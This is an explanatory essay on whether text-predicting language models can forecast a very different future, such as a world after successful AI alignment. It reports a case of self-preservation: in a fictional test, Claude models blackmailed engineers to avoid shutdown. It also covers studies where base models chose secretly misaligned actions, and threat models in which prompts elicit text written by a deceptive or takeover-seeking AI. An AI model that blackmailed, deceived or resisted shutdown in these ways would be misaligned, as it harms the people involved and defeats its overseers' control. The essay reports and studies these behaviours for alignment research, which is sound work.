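# Can a predictor trained on human text forecast a world very unlike ours, such as the world after successful AI alignment?

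## What a text predictor is, and what it would mean for it to forecast a very different world

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. People ask assistants built on such models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about the future. Some of these questions are about a future with no close precedent, such as a world where researchers have succeeded in building very capable AI systems that reliably do what people want. All the text used to train today's models comes from before such a world, which may never arrive. Whether a model can still forecast that world reliably depends on what these models learn, how much about the future can be inferred from present-day text, and what counts as a forecast.

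### Learning to predict text

Developers collect a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections in its network, so that the token that did come next would have got a slightly higher probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model is trained on billions or trillions of examples in this first stage, which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

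Training lowers a model's surprisal, which measures in bits how improbable a text is according to the model. Researchers also use surprisal to score models. A token with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the bits add. For example, three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a joint probability of 1/64, which is 6 bits. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes (an ordinary English letter takes one byte) makes passages of different lengths comparable. If those three tokens fill 12 bytes, the score is 0.5 bits per byte. The improbability of events can also be measured in bits, so an event with a one-in-1,024 chance has a surprisal of 10 bits. But the surprisal of a sentence about an event can differ from that of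 the event itself, because it also depends on the words used. A report of an election may have high surprisal because nobody expected the result, or because the winner has a rare surname.

Low surprisal takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and goes on to a worked solution. To put high probability on the right digits, a model needs some procedure for multiplication. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader argument. People write about what is around them, so a good enough predictor of their writing needs some model of the world, detailed near the writer and rougher further off. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, alongside others such as that a language model is a loose collection of rules of thumb. The difference matters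 for forecasting because there is no particular reason to expect rules of thumb tuned to present-day text to work on a changed world.

A language model learns to predict what comes next on the page, whereas a weather model learns to predict Tuesday's readings from Monday's. The first and second halves of a document usually date from about the same time, so predicting one from the other rarely involves moving forward in time. The documents may also come in any order, with a 2015 blog post before an 1850 sermon. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, the date of writing is another hidden fact the model must estimate from clues in the text. Ordinary training gives the model no practice at predicting text written after the latest date in its data.

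### Cutoffs, base models and assistants

That latest date, after which the training data should contain no text, is the model's training cutoff. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with an unusually early cutoff. They trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and chose the end of 1930 because works up to then are in the public domain in the United States. Keeping later text out was hard. An earlier, smaller version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. Such leakage can come from a modern document with a wrong date in its record, or from a recent editor's introduction to an old book.

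The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers keep commercial products current through further training and by connecting them to databases of recent facts. A chatbot may therefore answer a question about last week even though its original training text has a much earlier cutoff. Anyone who wants to test such a system's foresight must first work out what information it had access to.

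The first stage of training yields a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or more questions if the text looks like an exam paper. A base model can still act as a crude assistant. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the most probable continuation.

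Developers now change the weights again in a stage called post-training. They train the model on sample dialogues and reinforce the replies that human raters prefer. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, they reinforce correct replies. Forecasts can also be checked once the outcomes are known, so developers can reinforce accurate probabilities to produce a model specialised in forecasting.

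Marks and colleagues hold that an assistant is still largely a text predictor, which now predicts the lines of one particular character, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If they are right, different kinds of model would handle a question about 2050 differently. A base model continues with text that would plausibly follow the question. An assistant produces what a helpful, careful character would reply, and a specialised forecaster produces the sort of number that earned reward on past questions. Any of these answers might match the best estimate that the model's training could support, but none is guaranteed to.

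### What a prompt does

Conditioning a model means giving it some opening text, or prompt, and having it predict what would probably follow. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) illustrates this with a prompt that says an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, then introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before the strike. A powerful predictor's version of the broadcast would reflect how society would change in the meantime and how long before impact communications might fail.

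A prompt supplies only text, and the same text can come about in more than one way. Hubinger and colleagues compare the process by which writing reaches the training data to a camera. A prompt can condition a model only on what the camera shows, not directly on the facts behind the picture. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had already been through post-training, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it produced a page explaining that no single solution exists. When they presented the page as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the output opened with a claim to a full solution but continued in generalities. Both continuations are fair guesses at what a page with that heading would contain, but neither solves the alignment problem.

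Conditioning on a prompt also differs from changing the world. A falling barometer is evidence of coming rain, but pushing its needle down by hand does not affect the weather. Pushing the needle corresponds to a counterfactual, a question about a world in which something has been altered. A prompt works like the ordinary reading, so it is evidence about the past as well as the future. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday. Similarly, a prompt that implies alignment had succeeded by 2050 is evidence about what happened in the 2030s.

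### The world after successful alignment

Successful alignment is the outcome in which very capable AI systems reliably do what people want or value, and people do not lose control to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Many quite different worlds would meet this definition of success, because it does not specify whose wishes the systems serve or how people spend their days.

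No document comes from any of these future worlds. Many novels, essays and forecasts describe them, but none of their authors had been there. A model can learn from these texts what people of the 2020s expect or fear, which is useful information about the 2020s but not about the worlds described.

AI systems might also do much of the thinking and writing in such a world. Predicting a text usually involves predicting its author, and the authors in the training data are mostly human. A predictor of that world's research papers would have to anticipate arguments by authors more capable than any person, and perhaps more capable than the predictor. Present-day writing also takes for granted that most adults work for a living and that the pace of research depends on how many people have trained for it. A text predictor has learned these regularities from millions of documents written while they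 held, but they might not hold in that world.

Researchers call a case out of distribution when the process that produced the training data would rarely or never have produced it. This is different from being improbable. Suppose a diary records rain or sun for every day of a year, in a place where each is equally likely. Any particular diary has a probability of 1 in 2³⁶⁵, which makes it 365 bits unlikely, but all such diaries are ordinary and a predictor would have no difficulty with them. Successful alignment could be the reverse case. It is only 1 bit unlikely to someone who gives it even odds, but the data contain no document from the world that would follow.

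### Probabilities, descriptions and documents

A person curious about that world can ask a model for a probability, for a description, or for a document, and it matters which.

A probability needs a stated event, such as most adults in some country having no paid work in 2045. Forecasters usually mark such answers with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on average, while a forecast of 1 scores 0.20. Even a good forecaster will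 sometimes score 0.64 on a single question, so researchers average over many.

A description is harder to grade. Talkie describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. That is plainly wrong as a picture of the present, but railroads still exist, and any grade would depend on how one weighs what the description includes against what it omits. Adding detail also makes a description less likely to be entirely right. If it has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

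One can also ask for a document that someone in the future world would write, such as a court ruling or a research paper. This takes the world as given instead of estimating whether it will come about, and the document does not have to describe that world. The document may be useful without being an accurate forecast. For example, a computer can check a mathematical proof today even if it comes from a paper supposedly written in 2050. Most documents cannot be checked this way. Surprisal could in principle measure how well a model had anticipated the front pages of 2050, but only once the real ones exist.

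### What a forecast would have to get right

Given a prompt dated 2050, a model may estimate what people will write in 2050, or it may estimate what a present-day author would write under that date. The second estimate would not be a forecast and would be useless for learning about 2050. It would still be a sensible way to continue the text, because present-day and earlier authors wrote every page in the training data that carries such a date.

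Even a model that does forecast 2050 could be wrong, because present-day writing does not contain enough information to determine what will happen. A larger model can extract more from the same text, but only information that is already there.

People can already check talkie's picture of the 1930s, but nobody can check a forecast of 2050 until 2050, when it will have lost most of its use. Until then, the available evidence is indirect: results on questions that resolve within months, the performance of models with old cutoffs, and the record of human forecasters. Each needs a further argument that skill in that setting carries over to forecasting 2050. A model with a good record on next month's elections might still produce present-day fiction when given a 2050 date. Even if a model happened to be right about 2050, people might have no good grounds to rely on it.

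A few alignment researchers began asking these questions in 2022 because they wondered whether a predictor could supply research that nobody had done yet. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, sketched a prompt for an alignment textbook from the year 4000. Jermyn's follow-up, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022), proposed asking only for what the AI Alignment Forum, a website where such researchers publish, would contain in five years, because a prompt set fifty years ahead had a decent chance of returning the work of a deceptive AI. By January 2023 Hubinger and colleagues were considering a prompt for the forum's contents in 2050, while others doubted that any prompt could get a predictor to describe a world in which alignment had succeeded.

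## The argument that prompting cannot reach a world where alignment succeeded

In online discussions during 2022, sceptics questioned a plan to give a powerful language model the heading of a research post by a living alignment researcher, dated 2050, in the hope of reading the research early. They thought this was the best of the simple proposals for handing alignment research to an AI, because a faithful prediction of what researchers will write should be about as good as their actual work, and a computer could produce it sooner. But they objected that predicting what appears under a researcher's name in 2050 is different from letting that researcher work in peace until then.

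### A window of unknown width

A 2050 post that repeats what the researcher wrote in 2022 would be easy to predict but useless. A useful post would contain ideas that nobody has had yet, so the model must generalise far beyond its training text to predict one. A model that generalises this well will also have an estimate of what happens to the world by 2050. If it predicts that AI systems will have taken control by then, the most likely author of the post is one of those systems, writing under the researcher's name. The model would then output its best prediction of what that system would write, which might be intended to help the takeover.

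Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that most AIs in control of the world might not write forum posts. The danger requires only that some would, and that the predictor gives them some probability, because the prompt rules out every future in which no post appears. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a person with only human abilities who tries hard to do exactly what a hostile superintelligence would do. It would still be unwise to take that person's advice.

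The model therefore has to generalise far enough to produce new ideas, but not so far that it predicts the takeover. Nobody knows how wide this range is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful. Prompts set at nearer dates are safer, but fewer years of research are also less valuable. If a model assigns a 5% chance per year to a takeover, a prompt set three years ahead leaves 86% of its probability on worlds without one, while one set 27 years ahead leaves 25%.

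### Why the prompt cannot just specify a safe world

The sceptics argued that telling the model the post comes from a stable world where researchers have worked undisturbed for decades cannot rule out AI takeovers. Only a counterfactual could remove takeovers from the model's picture of the future. A prompt can only condition the model, which discards futures that do not fit the text. A hostile AI could write "we live in a stable, research-friendly world" as easily as a person could, so the futures it controls still fit.

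The sceptics also argued that all the training data comes from one world. The documents have different dates, so a model could learn how forum posts change from year to year and extend the trend, but they all belong to a single history in which AI either later takes over or does not. If that history is heading for a takeover, the training data contains no writing from a world that is not, and no phrase in a prompt would make such writing the likely continuation. The sceptics allowed one exception, a prompt containing a program that simulates researchers in safe surroundings, but anyone able to write that program would not need the language model.

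The argument for this claim doesn't fully support it. The training data also contain no writing from after a takeover, so if missing examples made good prediction impossible, the model should imitate a victorious AI poorly too. And a predictor that gives success a 1-in-32 chance must have some picture of success for a prompt to select, even if no document has ever tested that picture. How large the untested errors could be is a question for learning theory. The one-world claim is strongest if a takeover really is coming and the model can predict it. The sceptics acknowledged that the predictor's confidence matters here, not people's. People may be unsure about the future of AI while a very capable predictor gives one outcome a probability near 1, whether success or takeover.

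A true counterfactual would require changing the model's internals. By 2022 researchers had some success at making models answer as though particular facts were different, but nobody could do this for anything as complicated as "AI does not take over, and researchers solve the problem".

### The count in bits

The sceptics measured the size of the task in bits. If a model assigns a 1 in 32 chance to avoiding a takeover, the desired future is 5 bits unlikely. At 20 bits, the chance is about 1 in a million. They argued that the more bits people need, the less a predictor can help.

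One reason is that conditioning a model on a very unlikely outcome makes it predict strange worlds. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10 million to orderly success by researchers, and 9 in 10 million to a nuclear war or an asteroid strike that ends AI development. Given a future without an AI takeover, it would describe a ruined world nine times out of ten. If the probability of orderly success were instead 1 in 32, and the disasters stayed at 9 in 10 million, it would describe ruins only about 3 times in 100,000. The condition "AI did not take over" is therefore a fair description of success only if the model already assigns success a reasonably high probability. Otherwise, even an edit to the model's internals would have to specify the safe world in detail, because the model fills in anything left unspecified with the most probable version.

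### What an announcement of success is worth

People can put only text in a prompt, so the closest they can come to conditioning a predictor on "alignment succeeded" is to give it a document announcing that. Bayes' rule determines how much the announcement should change the predictor's estimate. Suppose a model assigns success a 1 in 32 chance and, for illustration, that such an announcement appears with probability 0.5 if alignment has succeeded and 0.05 if it has not. Out of 3,200 possible futures, 100 contain success, and 50 of those contain the announcement. The other 3,100 contain 155 false announcements. So 50 of the 205 announcements are true, and the model's estimate of success given the announcement should be about 24%.

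The same result comes from multiplying odds. The odds of success start at 1 to 31. The announcement is ten times as likely under success as under failure, which makes the odds 10 to 31. Other numbers give very different answers:

| Chance of success beforehand | Chance of announcement if success | Chance of announcement if failure | Chance of success given the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 24% |
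| 1 in 32 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 24% |
| 1 in 32 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 76% |
| 1 in 32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 1 in 32 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.001% |

An announcement of success shifts the odds only by the ratio of its probability under success to its probability under failure, so making it rarer by the same factor in both cases changes nothing. If it is equally likely in both cases, the prompt leaves the odds unchanged. If a hostile AI would be certain to publish one and a successful world might not, the announcement is evidence against success. To bring an outcome with a prior probability of 1 in 32 (5 bits) up to even odds, the document must be 31 times as likely under success as under failure. A 20-bit outcome needs a document about a million times as likely, and few documents are that hard to fake.

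More documents can help. A second announcement that is also ten times as likely if alignment succeeded as if it did not would raise the probability of success from 24% to 76%, provided its errors are independent of the first one's. But an AI able to forge one announcement could probably forge both, and then the second would add almost no evidence.

This matters even to someone who has no interest in alignment research and only wants to know what an aligned world would be like. In the 24% case, about 24 of every 100 continuations would come from worlds where alignment had succeeded. The rest would come from authors who were mistaken or lying, and a reader couldn't tell from the text which were which.

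### Conditions that are implausible today

The problem remains even if the date is moved back to the present. Hubinger and colleagues consider a model that never predicts the future and treats every prompt as a text from today, which may be how some models work. A full solution to alignment would be astonishing this week, so the model may put most of its probability on an astonishing cause, such as a hidden AI that has fooled everyone. They compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional humans in 1990 but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. They also note that the model might infer only that alignment research is further along in the world the prompt describes, which would make its predictions less strange.

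They then identify a floor below which no prompt can push the risk. Suppose a model assigns a 1-in-1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists and can forge any observation. If someone prompts with an event that had a 1-in-100 chance of happening by ordinary means, the probability that it was forged is about 9%. If the event had a one-in-a-million chance, that probability is 99.9%. The relevant probabilities are the model's own. A person might think a nuclear war fairly likely and use one in a prompt to rule out later AI development, without knowing that the model assigns it almost no probability.

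Hubinger and colleagues discuss many such conditions, including disasters at chip factories, a collapse in supply chains and a long loss of interest in AI. Each lowers the chance that somebody builds a dangerous AI later, but none can lower the chance that one already exists. Training only on older text would help, since a hidden superintelligence was less plausible in the past, but it would give the predictor much less to learn from. Without some such fix, they write, predictors are safe for this purpose only in worlds that were going to be safe anyway. They see some room to reduce the risk from AIs built later with a prompt that describes laboratories coordinating and testing their systems better than real ones do, if people know which precautions to ask for.

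### Fiction, weather and repeated days

Some participants thought the sceptics had overlooked fiction, since novels are set in all sorts of worlds and models continue them well. The sceptics answered that people living in this world wrote all those novels, whereas the person writing the prompt wants what someone living in a safe 2050 would write, including discoveries that no present-day author could have put in a story. Fiction even makes the task harder. One forum has hosted a game in which members write encyclopedia articles from the future, so a present-day writer is already a likely source of a prompt in that form.

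The defenders of prompting replied that a better prompt or a bigger model could lead the model to treat the text as a factual post and extrapolate current trends. Whether models treat text with a future date this way is an empirical question. The sceptics accepted that the approach might work for the date, but denied that it would work for the safety of the world, which is not a trend in the data.

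Another objection was to the count in bits. A text can be extremely unlikely and still easy to continue, like the diary of rain and sun, so improbability alone does not measure how far a model has to generalise. Because weather affects election turnout, the objector suggested a prompt listing ordinary daily weather that happens to get politicians elected who favour very strict rules on AI. The prompt would then describe a path to a safer world without including any unusual days.

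The difficulty, as the objector recognised, is that the pattern now serves a purpose. Someone who walks into a room and finds ten coins all showing heads assumes that somebody arranged them, not that they landed that way by a 1-in-1,024 chance. Suppose a model gives one chance in a billion to a hidden AI that controls the weather and wants exactly this election result. Twenty specified days, each with even odds of rain, have a chance of about one in a million, so the hidden AI accounts for only 0.1% of the cases that fit. With forty days, the chance falls to about one in a trillion, and the hidden AI accounts for 99.9%. A meaningless pattern would not cause this shift, because a weather controller would be no more likely than chance to produce it. The objection therefore succeeds against bits as a measure of distance, but it does not show that someone can steer towards a safe world without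 also making a hidden controller more likely.

A third group wanted to avoid distant dates. The model would repeatedly predict one researcher's day of work. Each simulated morning, the researcher remembers nothing of the earlier rounds but finds a written record of them and continues from it. The simulated date stays close to the present, so an AI takeover matters only if one could happen now, and the real researcher can check whether the predictions are still accurate.

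Hubinger and colleagues distrusted loops of this kind because a year of research is less likely to appear overnight than to take a year, and feeding each output into the next prompt multiplies the improbabilities. If the forger again has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and each sudden delivery of research has a 1-in-100 chance of an innocent explanation, the forger accounts for 9% of the worlds that fit after one delivery and 91% after two. The repeated day is safer if researchers really do work this way, because a thick notebook on the desk then has an ordinary explanation.

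They preferred many short, separate predictions, each from a mild prompt. That has a drawback too. If each run has an independent 1% chance of imitating a deceptive AI, a hundred runs will contain one such imitation on average. If the 1% reflects only the users' uncertainty, and the model would produce the same kind of output every time, then the runs are all safe or all unsafe, and extra runs add no risk. The method also assumes that alignment research splits into pieces small enough to finish separately, but a problem that needs decades of connected thought would not split this way.

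### The case for careful prompts

Arun Jose was more hopeful in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*. Conditioning selects outcomes by how likely they are, whatever purpose they serve. A predictor asked for a lot of paperclips describes someone buying them from a shop, while a system built to maximise paperclips might do something drastic. A mild prompt should therefore lead to a world close to the real one.

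Jose illustrated the weak point with an example from a Harry Potter fan novel. Someone with a time machine arranges to receive a slip of paper from their future self, so that only the correct password should make the history consistent. The slip may instead read "Do not mess with time", which is also consistent and simpler to bring about. Jose proposed extra conditions to exclude such unwanted explanations, but accepted that each could make the predicted world less like the real one.

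Such conditions can be elaborate. In the full prompt for Jermyn's textbook from the year 4000, given in *Conditioning Generative Models*, humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in 2000, makes any chip with more than 10,000 transistors a controlled substance and spends 2% of GDP on alignment. This continues for 2,000 years, and then people spend another century checking the textbook. Jermyn would generate several textbooks from slightly different histories and compare them. One commenter feared that the most likely world fitting such a description was one where a deceptive AI had recently taken over and was staging odd events so that somebody would simulate it. Another asked why that should be more likely than people doing something unusual. The answer depends on the two probabilities in the forger example, which neither side had a way to measure.

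The prompt also contradicts the training data, since a model trained on news from 2022 has ample evidence that no ban took effect in 2000. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model might treat such a prompt as alternative history, as fiction or as a sign that someone has tampered with the record. It might also fail to work out the consequences of the change. A model conditioned on a history without an industrial revolution could still describe aeroplanes, because they are so common in its training text. Jermyn soon adopted a stricter rule that allowed only conditions about the future.

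*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) defends prompting by arguing that models at the time were very unlikely to simulate a manipulative AI, so slightly raising that risk was worthwhile if it reduced a likelier danger, such as running out of time. If the sceptics are right that the risk of simulating such an AI grows as predictors generalise better, the low estimate does not carry over to much more capable models.

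The camps gave fairly similar practical advice. The sceptics said that if a very powerful model arrived within a month and nobody could delay its release, people should prompt it for future alignment research, starting with dates close to the present and reading the output before going further.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

The discussion so far has assumed that the model's predictions don't affect the future. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a model that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. Researchers call a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct after people react to it.

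More than one forecast can be correct when publishing a forecast affects the outcome. Suppose the chance of a market crash is 10% if the published forecast is below 50%, and 99% if it is 50% or higher. Forecasts of 10% and 99% are then both correct. A correct forecast of probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), where lower is better, so the 10% forecast scores 0.09 and the 99% forecast scores about 0.01. A system that chose its forecasts purely for accuracy would publish the 99% forecast, making a crash much more likely. Hubinger and colleagues worry about the same incentive on a larger scale, because a very predictable world need not be a pleasant one; they note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

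Forecasts of alignment might also feed back in this way. One participant in the 2022 debate imagined a model whose help doubles the chance of success, and concluded that the only consistent forecast is certain success. Five doublings would raise a chance of 1/32 to 1, but doubling zero gives zero, so certain failure is also a consistent forecast. A confident forecast of success could just as easily lower the chance by making people careless.

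Whether a language model would look for fixed points depends on its training. In ordinary training the document already exists, so the model's output can't affect the text it is scored against. Jose thought this would discourage a model from allowing for its own influence, because doing so would make it worse at predicting existing text. Hubinger and colleagues are less sure, because the training data contain no case where the model's prediction could have affected the text, so a model that allows for its influence only when it has some would score just as well. Jose's early trials with GPT-3 suggested that it drew on how people generally react to GPT-3's output and did nothing more sophisticated, but a stronger model might behave differently.

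The protection weakens once developers train models on more than existing text. When human raters score a model's replies, the score depends on how the reply affects the rater. Text written with one model's help can also enter the training data of the next. One proposed safeguard is to rank the models and train each only on text by people and lower-ranked models. The lowest-ranked model then learns only from human writing, and no model learns from its own output, even through other models.

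### Stories about AI that might come true

Predictions about AI can also affect AI when they end up in its training data. Language models are trained on many texts about machines that deceive their makers or seize power, and they might learn to behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced documents that discussed AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the main training data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

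The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its own successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the other 1,503. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

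| Training text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Stories of good AI behaviour had a large effect that extended to unfamiliar scenarios, while extra stories of bad behaviour had only a small effect, limited to familiar ones. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on stories of well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, which is not what we would expect if such stories were simply self-fulfilling. The models were small, the scenarios were short multiple-choice questions,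 and the researchers did only one training run for each condition.

A base model that picks an action for "an AI assistant" is in effect predicting what such an assistant would do. Changing about 1% of the model's training data moved that prediction from 45% to 9%, although nothing about real AI systems had changed. A model's forecast of how AI will behave in 2050 could depend just as heavily on the mix of stories in its training data.

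OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a follow-up on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI (roughly 340 million tokens), a second on as many about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In most of the chat tests, which were less like the documents, the first two copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, whether the AI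 in them behaves well or badly.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) discusses a fictional test in which earlier Claude models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of runs for Claude Opus 4. The company now attributes this largely to the model's initial training on text, which later training had failed to correct. According to Euronews (2026), it believes the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil. Anthropic reports that the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on stories about admirable AIs together with documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character the company wants the model to have. In a separate comparison, models that started out better aligned kept their lead through further reinforcement learning.

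Differences in method may explain why Anthropic's gains lasted and OpenAI's mostly did not. Anthropic's documents described a whole character and its principles, and its later training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI used only fictional scenarios and left safety out of the later training. Anthropic's result doesn't show what caused the blackmail, because good stories could lower the rate whether or not bad ones had raised it. Tice and colleagues' filtered model is more direct evidence that existing writing about AI does harm, but their filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as portrayals of AI as a villain.

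## What learning theory says about predicting a changed world

Two worlds could contain exactly the same human text up to a model's training cutoff, even if researchers later align very capable AI in one and fail in the other. Identical training runs in the two worlds would produce identical models with identical forecasts. A 0.9 probability of success would be a good forecast in one world and a bad one in the other. The worlds might differ in something nobody wrote down, such as an unnoticed flaw in a training method, or only in chance events after the cutoff. This problem, called underdetermination, affects every learner, and more text from before the cutoff removes it only if that text records the difference.

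### Two curves with the same beginning

Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and grows by 10% a step, so it equals 1.1ᵗ after t steps. A second quantity also starts at 1 and grows at almost the same rate at first, but slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000. After t steps it equals 1,000 × 1.1ᵗ / (999 + 1.1ᵗ).

| Step | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 6.69 |
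| 40 | 45.3 | 43.3 |
| 70 | 790 | 442 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 932 |

At step 20 the curves differ by less than 1%, but at step 100 one is about fifteen times the other. If each measurement has a random error of around 1%, all the measurements up to step 20 would typically shift even odds between the curves to only about 2 to 1. Measurements up to step 40 would be enough to tell which curve is right, but a higher ceiling takes longer to detect. With a ceiling of a million, the curve reaches 13,593 at step 100, still within 1.4% of growth without limit.

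A forecaster at step 20 who averages the two predictions for step 100 gets about 7,356, which is badly wrong in both worlds. Reporting both predictions with a probability for each would be better, but the forecaster would have to base those probabilities mostly on something other than the measurements.

A language model's training text also describes many things that grew quickly and then levelled off, from bacteria in a dish to railway networks. These cases support predicting a ceiling here too, but that prediction depends on the new case resembling the old ones, and the old cases cannot confirm that it does.

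According to the no-free-lunch theorem, as loosely stated in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function could have produced the data. Suppose a machine has printed a 0 or a 1 every day for ten days, and every possible sequence is equally likely. Half of the sequences that fit those ten days continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so every rule for predicting day eleven is right half the time. Learning works in practice because the world does not produce all sequences equally often, and because learners favour some patterns over others, which researchers call inductive bias.

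Simple tests partly reveal the inductive biases of language models. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models such as GPT-4o a few points from an unknown curve and asked for its value elsewhere. Many curves fitted the points, but the models' answers lay along one coherent curve, even when the researchers asked about each location separately. Given two points on a bell-shaped curve, the models often placed the peak between them. Naming the right type of curve in the prompt improved predictions from the same points, and naming a wrong type made them worse.

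The models were also poor at recognising how much the points left open. With a neutral prompt, their uncertainty often had little relation to the real ambiguity, or was lower where the ambiguity was greater. Warning them that more than one curve could fit the points helped when they gave one value at a time, but much less when they gave all the values together. Lei and Cooper did not let the models reason step by step, and doing so might have improved the results. Still, a question about 2050 leaves far more open than a missing stretch of curve, and much of a model's answer could likewise come from the question's wording.

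### A limit on error in a new setting

Theorists have also worked out how much worse a predictor can get when it moves from one setting to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that a company trains on one group's email and then uses for somebody else's. They proved a bound for yes-or-no predictions of this kind. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it is:

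error in new setting ≤ error in old setting + ½ × distance + λ

The distance depends on which predictors the learner can choose among. For each pair of predictors, how often the two disagree may differ between the two settings. The distance is twice the largest such difference. Researchers can estimate it from unlabelled email by training a classifier to tell which group a message came from. If the classifier is accurate, the distance is large.

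The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the old and new settings that any single available predictor can achieve. If λ is large, no available predictor does well in both settings, so there is no reason to expect that training in the old one will find a predictor that does well in the new one.

Suppose a filter misclassifies 3% of the old email. Suppose also that, for any two filters, the rate of disagreement differs by at most 8 percentage points between the old and new email, and that λ is 4%. The filter will then misclassify at most 3 + 8 + 4 = 15% of the new email. If the total were 50%, the bound would guarantee no better accuracy than tossing a coin, and at 100% it would guarantee nothing.

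Nobody can calculate the bound for the world after successful alignment, because estimating the distance requires at least unlabelled samples from that world, and estimating λ also requires the correct answers. Letting the predictor use the date doesn't help. A predictor that follows one rule before 2040 and another afterwards could be right in both periods, which makes λ small. But the learner can then also choose between predictors that agree on everything before 2040 and on nothing afterwards. This pushes the distance to its maximum, and the training data contain no evidence for choosing between them.

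When a bound is uninformative, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a predictor will do well, but the predictor still might. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how performance changes with time in practice. They trained small language models, each on web text from a single year between 2013 and 2025, then tested each one on text from other years and compared it with a model trained on the test year. The extra surprisal grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test. It grew faster when the test text was later than the training text than when it was earlier, perhaps because later writers know about earlier events.

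Some of the change came from how the text was gathered. For example, the web archive behind all three of the study's collections expanded its coverage in 2017. The study scored the models on the words of later text, not on later events. Its smooth trend covers about a dozen years of fairly continuous history, with no break like the arrival of AI systems that do most of the world's thinking.

### When the same situation has a different outcome

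A world can change so that different situations occur, or so that the same situations lead to different outcomes. Suppose a hospital trains a program to predict recovery from pneumonia using records of patients under 50. If the hospital starts treating people in their eighties, the program must make predictions for patients unlike those in its records. If the hospital instead introduces a much better drug, more patients recover than before, so the program's predictions are wrong even for people exactly like those in its records.

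Ben-David and colleagues give a simpler version of their bound with a separate term for this second change, which they expected to be small in practice. That is reasonable for spam, because most people agree on what counts as spam, but less reasonable for a world with aligned AI. In present-day text, a company whose orders double usually hires people. If AI systems did the work, a company whose orders doubled might hire nobody.

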